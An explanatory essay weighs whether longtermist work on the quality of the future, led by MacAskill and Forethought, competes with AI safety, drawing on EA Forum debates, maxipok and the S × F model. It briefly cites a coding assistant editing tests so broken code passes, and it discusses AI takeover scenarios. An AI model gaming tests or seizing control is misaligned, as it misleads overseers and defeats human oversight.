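# Does work on the quality of the long-run future take effort away from AI safety?

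## What is flourishing-focused work, and how did it grow alongside AI safety?

Flourishing-focused work is research, policy and advocacy whose main aim is to raise the value of the long-run future, assuming humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without a catastrophe. People who do it ask what legal rights AI systems should have, who should own the resources of outer space, and how to keep a small group from using AI to seize a state. AI safety, an older and much larger field, is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, especially from AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'. The two fields try to recruit many of the same people and approach many of the same donors, so people in both argue over whether growth in one takes staff and money from the other.

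Many of those people accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Far more people may live in the future than live now, and a lasting change could affect all of them. Many also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Much of the dispute has taken place on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board.

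Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A coding assistant that edits the tests so that broken code passes is misaligned in a small way. The large-scale worry is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against humans' will.

Both sides also use three terms to compare problems. Marginal value is the good that one more person or dollar does, given what others are already spending. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size, and tractability is how much of it a given amount of extra effort would solve. Suppose a town can hire one more lifeguard. The north beach has ten lifeguards, and the south beach has as many swimmers but no lifeguards. The south beach is more neglected, and the new lifeguard would have a higher marginal value there because a first lifeguard would probably save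 more lives than an eleventh. But if swimmers at the south beach die of cold shock before anyone could reach them, the problem there is barely tractable, and the new lifeguard should go to the north beach.

### What "survival" means

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) defines a failure to survive as anything that soon locks the world into a future of almost no value. (A lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world persists for a very long time.) This includes a pandemic that kills everyone, but also a takeover by AI systems that care about nothing worthwhile, even if they leave humans alive. Flourishing is how good the future is, given survival, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill multiplies survival by flourishing to get the value of the future, and thinks flourishing has much more room to rise than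 survival.

The everyday sense of "extinction" caused trouble in March 2025, when the EA Forum held a week of debate on a single statement. The statement, as worded in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (Tremlett, 2025), was that, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to increase the value of futures where we survive. "Our" covered all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. MacAskill pointed out during the week that this definition allows for two kinds of extinction. Human extinction means that no members of the human lineage remain, counting descendant species and uploaded minds, while total extinction means that no Earth-originating intelligence remains. If an AI civilisation killed every human and survived, that would be human extinction but not total extinction.

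On that wording, most AI safety work landed on the side of "increasing the value of futures where we survive". A researcher who would spend every spare dollar on preventing takeover could honestly vote against the statement, and so could someone who wanted to spend it on space law. MacAskill suggested separating four activities:

- ensuring that Earth-originating intelligence has a future at all
- making human-controlled futures better
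- making AI-controlled futures better
- making human-controlled futures more likely

Most AI safety work belongs to the fourth, and most work on flourishing belongs to the second. The third doesn't fit neatly under either label, because it aims to make the outcome worth something even if AI ends up in charge. MacAskill's later definition of survival removes much of the confusion by grouping takeover by valueless AI with extinction.

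Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a comment on Tremlett's announcement that the chance of human extinction given an AI takeover is about one in three. MacAskill was more optimistic in a May 2026 comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), putting humanity's chance of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowers it at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He argued that an AI civilisation would need only a weak motive to keep people alive, because all of present civilisation uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. Tristan Katz objected in the same thread that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

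Nobody has data on this, and the estimates are guesses. The larger point holds even if Katz is right about humans, because the AI systems would still be there. MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. If AI takes over, something will very probably still settle space and use its resources, but it is unclear whose purposes it will serve. In that sense, most AI safety work is about who or what guides the future, so it has more in common with flourishing-focused work than the word "survival" suggests.

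### How the work grew

In 2022 and 2023, the focus shifted away from longtermism and effective altruism and toward the existential risks themselves. In June 2022 the grantmaker Claire Zabel recommended this shift to people recruiting for work on existential risk. MacAskill, who recounts this in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), thinks the advice may have been right at the time. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's main donors, collapsed, and public interest in AI surged. Both events pushed in the direction Zabel had recommended, and MacAskill thinks they pushed too far. AI safety became a field with its own institutions, and its student groups often displaced effective altruism groups at universities.

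Forethought, a research group founded by Max Dalton, Tom Davidson, Amrit Sidhu-Brar and MacAskill, started work in mid-2024. They founded it after a series of seminars, using what remained of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. When they announced the group publicly in March 2025, they gave it two lines of research, one on the many problems that explosive technological growth would bring and the other on how to reach a near-best future instead of merely avoiding catastrophe. They thought it most likely that AI would do most AI research within two to eight years.

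*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a long paper published alongside the launch, argues against what MacAskill and Moorhouse call the "all or nothing" view of alignment. On this view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and people use aligned AI to solve everything else. Their argument starts from a forecast about research. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. People would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, without being able to think or legislate any faster than they do now.

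AI takeover is the first of the "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Moorhouse list. The others include seizure of power by whichever humans control the most capable AI, new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings, property claims in space, and damage to society's ability to reason together. They grant that aligned AI could solve some of these, but argue that others would arrive too early for it to solve, or would need agreements that people can only reach beforehand.

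The philosophical case followed on 3 August 2025, after what MacAskill describes as about eight years of work, with Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of five essays and a supplement. *Better Futures* argues that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best feasible one, that society is unlikely to reach that range by default, and that some actions taken soon could have lasting effects. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill places flourishing "in the same ballpark of priority" as survival. He cites tractability as his reason for not ranking it higher, and considers it the strongest argument against his own position.

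MacAskill's stated goal is "viatopia", a state of society from which people could steer towards very good outcomes without first deciding what those outcomes are. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could thrive, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions.

Attention to this work has grown since. Forethought reports on its *Donate* page that it published more than 20 research papers in its first year. It adds that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours named this research as a main influence on its new ranking of world problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. In April 2026, the EA Forum devoted a week to the essays, introduced in Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026). By then MacAskill was working on the character that companies should give their AI models and on ways to make deals with misaligned systems,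 according to Wiblin's *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026). In October, he and Mia Taylor addressed donors in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

All of this measures attention, and much of it comes from Forethought itself. A commenter named Serhat wrote on the group's fundraising page, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, that papers, podcast views and influence within one research community do not show that anyone has reduced a risk in the real world.

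Similar ideas have appeared outside longtermism. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want from AI. Cave, who directs research centres at Cambridge, wants a utopianism of "humility and hope", which is close in spirit to viatopia.

### What MacAskill asked effective altruists to do

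*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which MacAskill posted on 10 October 2025, is the proposal that most directly raises the question of whether flourishing-focused work takes effort away from AI safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert.) MacAskill had noticed that some effective altruists saw the movement as a legacy that could fade now that AI safety no longer needed its support, while others wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and giving. He instead wanted the movement to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI.

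MacAskill lists the existing causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work such as building the movement. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* keeps all five and adds eleven. Three concern the character, welfare, and economic and political rights of AI systems themselves. Five concern human politics and judgement: coups carried out with AI, the preservation of democracy, AI-driven persuasion, AI tools for better reasoning and coordination, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit without a sudden takeover. The rest are space governance, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and "macrostrategy", the study of which large problems matter most. He calls the list illustrative and does not expect the items to get equal weight.

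He also attached rough numbers.

| Part of the movement | Share MacAskill proposes |
|---|---|
| Course curricula | Perhaps 30% or more on causes beyond AI safety, biological risk, animal welfare and global health |
| Online public debate | Perhaps 50% on making the transition to a post-AGI society go well |
| People's main work | Perhaps 15% outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30% or more |
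| People's future plans | 50% or more with a possible move into these areas in mind |

In a movement of 1,000 people, that would mean about 150 working mainly on the newer causes at first and 300 or more later. The figures don't cover where those people would come from. They could be newcomers, people leaving global health, or people who would otherwise have gone into AI safety. MacAskill thinks a person who enters one of these areas generally does more good than one more person in technical safety or safety-related governance, largely because these areas are more neglected. AI safety has training fellowships and well-paid jobs, while for many of the other areas the pipeline "is almost nonexistent".

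MacAskill answers "No!" when asked whether the movement should go all in on preparing for AGI. He says people should judge for themselves where they can do the most good, and that there is a reasonable chance better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years. He concedes that his main arguments might look very weak to someone who thinks takeover very probable. His biggest caution is that the newer areas have few organisations that could employ anyone, so he expects most people to pursue other careers for now and switch later. The near-term loss to AI safety is therefore smaller than one would infer from the percentages, at least if people follow his advice.

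MacAskill thinks replacing EA student groups with AI safety groups is probably a mistake, at least to the extent it has happened, and he would like campuses to have both. He grants the strength of the best counterargument, which is that AI safety is booming and a campus without a safety group misses out.

### The shift away from extinction

By May 2026 Hutchinson, herself a longtermist, had the impression that people who cared about the very distant future had changed their priorities. A decade earlier, she wrote, they had mostly worried about events that would kill everyone, but now they worried much more often about dangers they did not expect to cause extinction, such as extreme concentration of power. She found this puzzling, because extinction is clearly permanent and the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries.

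Some of the reasons Hutchinson collected are based on evidence about the world. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected, since language models learn human concepts in training and can interpret vague requests. More people also work on alignment now, so one more may add less. AI progress has been gradual enough to give ambitious people time to plan how to control the technology, but too quick to give governments enough time to respond. She also thinks the American government is in a worse state than she would have expected at this stage, with less respect for the separation of powers and unusual hostility to AI safety laws.

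People could also have changed their minds for reasons that do not justify the change. The turnover of OpenAI's board made AI companies' pursuit of power vivid, even to people who should have foreseen it. American politics grew more tribal. The coalition concerned with AI also widened to include many people who do not think about the far future and who find concentration of power easier to believe in than extinction. Hutchinson was inclined to give non-extinction risks somewhat more weight than before, but was nervous that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

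Her starting point was an impression, which some commenters interpreted differently. Tobias Häberli remembered more talk of positive visions ten years earlier and thought the focus on extinction had peaked two or three years before her post, which would make the change partly a return to earlier interests. Jordan Arel suggested that the people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists, so those who kept the label seemed more interested in other things. MacAskill thought the shift was real and cited a small survey from early 2026, but added that AI safety still received far more money and labour than work on concentration of power.

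Critics say that flourishing-focused work takes people and money from efforts to prevent an AI takeover that may be only a few years away. Defenders reply that much of this effort would never have gone to AI safety, and that the rest can do at least as much good on neglected questions about what kind of future humanity gets if it keeps control.

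## Why do critics say this work comes too soon?

Most critics of flourishing-focused work accept that a flourishing future would be worth far more than a mediocre one. Their objection is to the timing. They think people should get the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI before spending scarce effort on anything that matters only afterwards. Put together from several critics, the case has six premises:

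1. If alignment fails, the future has almost no value, whatever else anyone has achieved. An AI that has seized control has no reason to honour a space treaty or a charter of AI rights.
2. Failure is likely enough to dominate the decision.
3. Little time remains. AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years, before research on the long-run future can affect anything.
4. Questions about quality can wait. If people keep control of AI, they can take these questions up later, with more knowledge and with AI to help them.
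5. People and money are scarce, and whatever goes to flourishing would otherwise go to safety.
6. Nobody knows how to improve the futures in which we survive.

Critics draw two conclusions from this. The strong one is that work on flourishing should stop until AI is safe, and the weak one is that people should do less of it now. Suppose 100 people work on safety and ten on flourishing. Under the strong conclusion, all ten should move to safety, including whoever has the best project. Perhaps only the person with the least promising project should move under the weak one.

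Both conclusions need premise 5. If the ten would otherwise have gone into animal welfare or academic philosophy, closing their projects would add nobody to AI safety. The strong conclusion also needs either premise 4 or premise 6 to hold almost without exception. Nothing is lost by waiting if every question about quality can wait, and there is no point in trying if nobody can improve the futures in which humanity survives. But a single urgent question that somebody knows how to influence is an exception to both premises. The critic would then have to show that the danger is so great and so close that even the best flourishing project does less good than one more person in AI safety.

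The weak conclusion is much easier to defend, because partial versions of the other premises can together support it. Someone who thinks AI is 20 years away could still believe that takeover is likely and that most questions about quality can wait. Refuting any one premise other than premise 5 is therefore not enough to defeat the weak conclusion.

### Safety first, reflection later

The idea that safety should come first is older than the present dispute. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that says to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argued from the number of people who could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that number is about 10 quadrillion, assuming each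 lives for a century. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom added that unrestricted altruism is too rare to spread over "a plethora of feel-good projects", an early form of the worry about scarce people and money.

He put it more bluntly in an earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes him as saying that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total welfare and are neutral about risk.

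Bostrom supports the critics less than these lines suggest, because he counts much more than extinction as existential catastrophe. One of his categories is "flawed realization", in which humanity develops mature technology but permanently achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. His example is a rich civilisation of machines with no consciousness, where nobody enjoys the wealth. Someone who follows maxipok therefore has reason to do some flourishing-focused work, such as studying which machines are conscious. But improvements within the acceptable range have no value under maxipok, because raising a future from 50% to 60% of the best feasible one does not change the chance of an OK outcome.

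Bostrom also gives the classic argument for leaving questions about quality until later. We may not yet know what would count as a big win for humanity, he writes, so we should preserve and if possible improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He thinks people today can affect what happens after technological maturity only by making sure that humanity gets there in good condition. But his idea of good condition is demanding. It includes sounder judgement, better global coordination and uncorrupted values, which is close to what MacAskill calls viatopia.

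MacAskill and Guive Assadi replied to Bostrom in January 2026. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, they argue that maxipok makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. They imagine governments forming a strong world government to remove a 1% risk that terrorists will wipe out humanity with bioweapons. The world government removes the risk, but it also locks in authoritarian control and lowers the value of all later civilisation by 5%. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government would be worth 100, the expected value is 99 if the governments do nothing and 95 if they act. Someone who follows maxipok would still choose to act, because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

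A commenter answered that a rule of thumb should be judged by whether people do better with it than with other rules, so finding a case where it goes wrong doesn't refute it. Another pointed out that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. That is a good reason to start with survival in diplomacy, but a weaker reason for philosophers or lawyers to stop working on the harder questions.

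Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) turned the same order into a plan for humanity. MichaelA's *What is existential security?* (2020) quotes its three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low, then holds a "Long Reflection" on which future it wants, and only then tries to achieve its potential. The risk must also keep falling, because at a steady 1% per century, catastrophe would come after about 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering one.

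After that, we will have "room to breathe", Ord says in a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. The reflection could take centuries or more, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry. *The Long Reflection* (Ord, 2020), an excerpt from the book, shows the plan's moral appeal most clearly. In it, Ord describes injustices that people still inflict on each other and on billions of farmed animals, and writes that we can end them "if we survive". On this view, postponing the pursuit of an ideal future helps protect that future.

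Ord's plan doesn't support the strong conclusion either. As MichaelA notes, Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so work to stop a small group from using AI to seize permanent power belongs in his first phase. Ord also thinks lasting safety will take major changes to norms and institutions, and that some people can pursue these while others work on the immediate dangers. The plan does give a reason to postpone choosing among good futures, so critics of flourishing-focused work can fairly cite it against attempts to design a utopia now. It is a much weaker argument against trying to prevent a dictator from making that choice for everyone.

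### Does anyone know how to improve the long-run future?

During the debate week of March 2025, David Manheim (2025), who works on catastrophic risks, made the fullest case for premise 6 in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* He granted that the quality of the future matters and that effective altruists neglect it more than extinction. But he thought we know roughly where the danger of extinction comes from and have at least some ways to reduce it, if only by not causing it. Improving the futures in which we survive, he argued, means dealing with an open-ended set of possibilities that branch over centuries, with no single "control knob" to turn.

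Manheim also thought that most interventions would do good in some plausible futures and harm in others, and that nobody knows which futures are more likely. For example, legal rights for AI systems might protect billions of minds that can suffer, or they might give property and votes to systems that feel nothing and use these to push people aside. He added that there is very little historical evidence about how to guide civilisation over thousands of years. He made an exception for avoiding extinction.

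Nick Laing agreed with most of this but listed many cases in which people had deliberately made the future better, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas and access to free HIV treatment. In nearly all of them, he said, campaigners fought for a concrete change in law or custom in their own time. He added that good laws can then be hard to undo, citing Obamacare. Manheim thought Laing overstated the role of protest but accepted most of the list.

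These cases have lasted for decades or a couple of centuries, far short of the timescale Manheim had in mind, and a list of successes leaves out the campaigns that failed or backfired. Still, they suggest that flourishing projects have the best chance when they seek a concrete change that people could win now, such as a law that makes an AI-assisted coup harder. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists preventing autocracy, AI rights and the governance of deep space among MacAskill's priorities. Manheim's worry about unpredictable effects seems much stronger for space law than for preventing coups, because it is hard to think of many futures that a permanent dictatorship would improve.

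Other replies relied on technology. Tyler John, a grantmaker and philosopher, argued that people could build powerful AI agents whose goals are well understood and change only in predictable ways. He argued that such agents would have no natural competitors and no natural death, so they would decide what happens across the reachable universe, and whoever set their goals would shape the far future predictably. Derek Shiller argued more generally that past attempts to steer history strayed from their aims because people varied and outside events intervened, but that technology may let us build institutions that keep to their purpose for much longer.

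Manheim replied that giving powerful agents well-understood goals is AI alignment, which most people would class as preventing existential catastrophe. That is a fair point, and it means John's argument also supports more spending on safety. But somebody still has to decide which goals the agents get, and that is a question about flourishing. If alignment makes those goals last, the choice could be one of the most consequential anyone makes.

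Two days earlier, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen had raised the underlying disagreement in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum. Extinction is permanent, he said, while the effects of changing values or institutions usually fade unless some event locks them in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures therefore depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. He said AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or keep a ruler alive forever, and a group that settled a star system might be able to defend it against everyone else. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

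Nuño Sempere questioned the other half of Manheim's comparison, that the sources of extinction risk are well known. He pointed out that the review Manheim cited describes extinction as requiring events that are historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, and warns of "deep uncertainty". Manheim answered that the review's point was that human-made threats are the important ones. This doesn't fully meet the objection, since one can know that a threat is human-made without knowing how to stop it. AI takeover has never happened, so safety researchers also have to work without a historical record, but they have the advantage of being able to test today's models for early signs of the problem.

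Maxime Riché argued that the comparison was confused. Under the debate statement's wording, aligning AI counted as improving the value of futures where we survive, so Manheim could hardly call that category intractable while praising AI safety. Manheim replied that Riché was objecting to the debate week's framing. MacAskill later adopted definitions that count takeover by valueless AI as a failure to survive. Under those definitions, the contradiction disappears and Manheim's objection applies to work specifically focused on flourishing.

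MacAskill gave his reasons for optimism at Tremlett's symposium. He said it is hard to be confident that a problem is intractable when hardly anyone has worked on it, and that better-futures work covers many separate problems, which are unlikely all to be hopeless. The history of AI safety influenced him most. A decade earlier there was almost nowhere to work or donate outside two small institutes, and he had been very sceptical himself. Research and new organisations changed that, and he could now point to dozens of good places to work.

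That is decent evidence against dismissing a young field. But he picked a field that grew, and we can't tell from growth in the number of organisations how much they have reduced the risk of takeover. AI safety also took about a decade to grow that much. If powerful AI arrives in three years, work on flourishing may come too late even if it is tractable in principle.

### The case from little time

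Greg Colbourn, a donor to the campaign group Pause AI, argued at the symposium that extinction is probably too near for work on humanity's long-run direction to produce results in time. He put the chance of superintelligence within five years at more than 70%, and the chance that it would kill us if it arrived at about 90%. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 63% or more that superintelligence will arrive within five years and kill us.

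Colbourn also objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper on the intelligence explosion assumes that someone can align superintelligence, and cites no argument for this. He knew of no such argument and thought there were good ones against it, such as that a less intelligent species has never indefinitely controlled a more intelligent one. Manheim, who shared much of his alarm, thought people could control a system only slightly more intelligent than they are, if they tried hard enough. Colbourn answered that AI is unlikely to stop at that level.

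Tyler John responded with a simple model. He accepted a 90% chance of extinction and supposed that the best attainable futures are 1,000 times as valuable as the default future if we survive. If that default future is worth 1, the expected value of the world is 0.1. Removing the risk of extinction raises it to 1, while guaranteeing the best future whenever we survive raises it to 100. John concluded that preventing extinction deserves priority only if it is ten times as tractable. He was too generous to Colbourn, because the gains are 0.9 and 99.9, so preventing extinction would have to be about 111 times as tractable.

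John's comparison of the two projects depends on a factor of 1,000, which he admitted was "super arbitrary". With a factor of ten, their gains would be equal. Colbourn asked why preventing extinction now should mean losing the better future permanently. He also thought preventing extinction was tractable enough to be the better project even on John's terms, because reaching the best future requires an aligned superintelligence, which may be impossible.

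John's own choices were closer to Colbourn's position than his model was. He said he spent more of his resources on extinction risk, partly because "I'd really prefer not to die in my 30s". Colbourn said he felt the same about his 40s. People can have strong reasons, unrelated to the value of the far future, to work on safety, and these reasons get stronger as the expected date gets closer.

Michael Dickens (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. He writes about which causes donors should support, and he rejects premise 4. He thinks several problems besides alignment, including AI welfare, gradual disempowerment and moral error, may need solutions before anyone builds superintelligence, and that getting even one of them wrong could be catastrophic. But he doesn't expect research to solve them, because comparable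 problems in philosophy have seen little progress in 300 years and he expects little in the next ten.

He also doesn't expect AI to solve them in time. Trainers can't easily reward good philosophy, because experts can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's but may be unable to say whether Kant was better than Hume. AI would therefore get good at AI research first, and superintelligence would arrive before the philosophy was ready. Dickens concludes that a pause in AI development is the best answer, though he doubts that campaigners can achieve one. An AI-generated abstract of his 2026 essay *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose...* puts the chance of human extinction at 25% or more on the present course, and investment in making AI more capable at about 100 times the investment in aligning it.

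The commenter calebp replied to the first essay that superintelligent systems would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are now. Another commenter, Tax Geek, was researching one of these problems. Tax Geek wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring it about, and had some idea how to reduce the concentration of power. Dickens's argument is also weaker if partial progress counts. Solving two of eight problems achieves nothing if any one left unsolved ruins everything, but it is well worth doing if each problem does its own share of damage.

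Colbourn and Dickens both want a pause, and neither would choose first to move people from flourishing-focused work into alignment research. Colbourn doubts that alignment is possible. A pause would give people more time to work on both safety and the quality of the future, so even on these pessimistic views the two aims do not always conflict.

### Allies and reputation

Some critics worry more about losing allies than about losing researchers. At Tremlett's symposium, a commenter named OscarD noted that far more people want to prevent extinction than want to steer the long-run future, so work on extinction should be easier to advance but also less neglected. MacAskill agreed and thought neglectedness mattered more. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so by his reckoning Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe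 that killed them all. He expected people to act on this latent demand as the risks became clearer, but he thought almost nobody would ever demand that distant star systems be used well. Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted the calculation because officials use the figure to compare ordinary safety measures, and it may be a poor guide to what a country would pay to avoid extinction.

Johannes Ackva, who advises philanthropists, thought the debate week was a mistake. In *jackva's quick takes* he wrote that few interventions clearly serve only one side of the question, so settling it would change little, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would make effective altruists look out of touch to more than 95% of people trying to do good. He thought the movement was repeating its communication mistakes of 2022 and narrowing the coalition it could build. Wider support for preventing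 existential risk, broadly understood, would, he argued, make extinction less likely and also improve the futures in which we survive.

Ackva later clarified that people should be free to discuss anything on the EA Forum, but he objected to giving this question a week of official attention when American institutions and foreign aid were in crisis. Tremlett replied that he chose topics to make effective altruists examine their assumptions, not to generate publicity. He picked this one partly because members were unlikely to have settled opinions on it. He accepted that a casual visitor might think the topic reflected the movement's priorities, but thought hostile journalists could find material on the site anyway. He also thought the distinction could matter in practice, because AI safety is a broad field and people have to choose which of its problems to work on.

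Ackva gave no evidence that the week had lost the movement an ally, and Tremlett gave none that it had changed anyone's work. If Ackva is right that few projects serve only one aim, moving people between projects would help safety less than the critics hope. His complaint is a reason not to stage a public contest between survival and flourishing, but a much weaker reason to stop the research.

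## If nothing else matters when alignment fails, should alignment get everything?

Someone can accept premise 1, that failed alignment leaves the future with almost no value, and still have good reason to work on flourishing. Suppose a couple want to open a restaurant and have a 70% chance of getting a licence. If the council turns them down, their menu is worthless, so an hour spent on the menu is worth 70% of what it would be if they were sure of the licence. That hour could still help them more than another hour on an application they have already checked twice.

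MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell apply similar reasoning to the long-run future in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays. Their model is a single product:

V = S × F

V is the expected value of the long-run future, S is the chance of survival this century, and F is flourishing, the expected value given survival. MacAskill and Trammell also define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a future with almost no value as one within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

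The expected value of the future is the chance of survival (S) times the value if we survive (F), plus the chance of failure times the value if we fail. The second part is roughly zero because of how MacAskill and Trammell define failure, so only S × F remains.

Premise 1 is therefore part of the model. If S is 0, V is 0 no matter how high F is. A risk of failure reduces the value of flourishing-focused work but eliminates it only if catastrophe is certain. A project that raises F from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.08 to V when S is 0.8, 0.03 when S is 0.3, and 0.01 when S is 0.1, a 90% chance of catastrophe. The value of safety work is reduced too, because it depends on how good the future is after a catastrophe is prevented. If F is 0.1, raising S by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to V.

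### Which loss is larger?

In MacAskill's main example, which he says is close to his own view, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so V is 0.08. Completely solving non-flourishing would raise F to 1 and add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to V. Completely solving non-survival would raise S to 1 and add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The first gain is 36 times the second. On these numbers, raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

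Comparing S with F shows which problem is larger. The loss from non-flourishing is S × (1 − F), or S − SF, and the loss from non-survival is F × (1 − S), or F − SF. The difference is S − F, so the losses are equal when S = F, and non-survival is the larger problem whenever F is higher than S.

A pessimist might think we have only a 30% chance of surviving, but that survivors would do fairly well, with F at 0.5. The loss from non-flourishing is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the loss from non-survival is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, more than twice as much. This pessimist can use MacAskill's own formula to argue that survival is the bigger problem.

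The table below gives the loss from non-flourishing divided by the loss from non-survival. Non-flourishing is the larger problem wherever the figure is above 1.

| Chance of survival (S) | F = 0.1 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 171 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Even if one is pessimistic about survival, non-flourishing can still be the larger loss if one is also pessimistic about what comes after. Colbourn's estimated risk of 63% or more puts S at 0.37 at most. At S = 0.37, non-flourishing is about five times as large a loss as non-survival if F is 0.1, but non-survival is the larger loss if F is 0.5.

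In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill concedes, "If you have a very high 'p(doom)' then this argument doesn't go through". P(doom) is someone's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. With F at 0.1, "very high" means above 90%. The argument weakens well before that point, since the ratio falls from 36 to about 4 as S falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

A donor can't tell from these ratios where to give. One more percentage point of S adds F percentage points to V, and one more point of F adds S, so on MacAskill's numbers a point of F is worth eight times as much as a point of S. But the model omits what either point costs and how fast that cost rises as people finish the cheapest projects. If one point of S cost $100 million and one point of F cost $2 billion, a dollar spent on S would do 2.5 times as much good as a dollar spent on F.

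MacAskill and Trammell prefer the figure of 36 to eight because they compare equal fractional cuts in the two problems. Cutting non-flourishing by 1% raises F by 0.9 percentage points, while cutting the risk to survival by 1% raises S by only 0.2 points. This compares marginal value fairly only if both cuts take about the same effort, and they don't think that's true. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, partly because a single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, while rules on AI rights or space usually need governments to agree.

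They also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and that this roughly cancels the difference in tractability. Since they think non-flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem, their numbers, taken literally, would make flourishing about 100 times the priority. But they conclude only that the two are in the "same ballpark", as the main essays do. This caution seems right, because each of the three guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and multiplying them compounds the error.

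### How likely is survival?

MacAskill cited three estimates to show that most people expect us to survive. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the risk of extinction this century at about 4%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, put it at 1% in a survey. Ord put total existential risk at 16%. Only Ord's estimate covers something close to non-survival as defined in the model, because the other two cover extinction alone.

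Even the Metaculus figure depends on which question is used. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima 2017) stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. MacAskill's 4% probably came from a different set of questions. Forecasters' incentives are also skewed, because no one can get credit for correctly predicting extinction.

Seth Herd, who works on alignment full time, disputed these figures in the comments. He thought that nobody who looked at the problem in detail could defend a risk below 10%, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study it. Arepo asked for evidence and pointed out that people who study the case for doom and reject it have less reason to publish their views. Arepo also claimed that superforecasters usually make better forecasts than specialists. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, replied that nobody has established this.

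Will Aldred, who has worked full time in forecasting, thought Arepo trusted superforecasters too much on long-range questions. Superforecasters get good by making many predictions and quickly learning the results, which they can't do with extinction. He quoted Sempere's example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then a forecaster who always said 0% would have a better record than one who said 2%.

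Alignment researchers are self-selected, so their pessimism is weaker evidence than Herd suggests, but superforecasters' records are also weak evidence about unprecedented events. Herd had also thought MacAskill was claiming that survival was nearly certain. Ben West pointed out that MacAskill's example allowed for a 20% risk, and that he needed only to show that we are closer to the ceiling on survival than on flourishing. After MacAskill confirmed this, Herd found the argument fascinating and said we should tilt a little towards futures with more flourishing.

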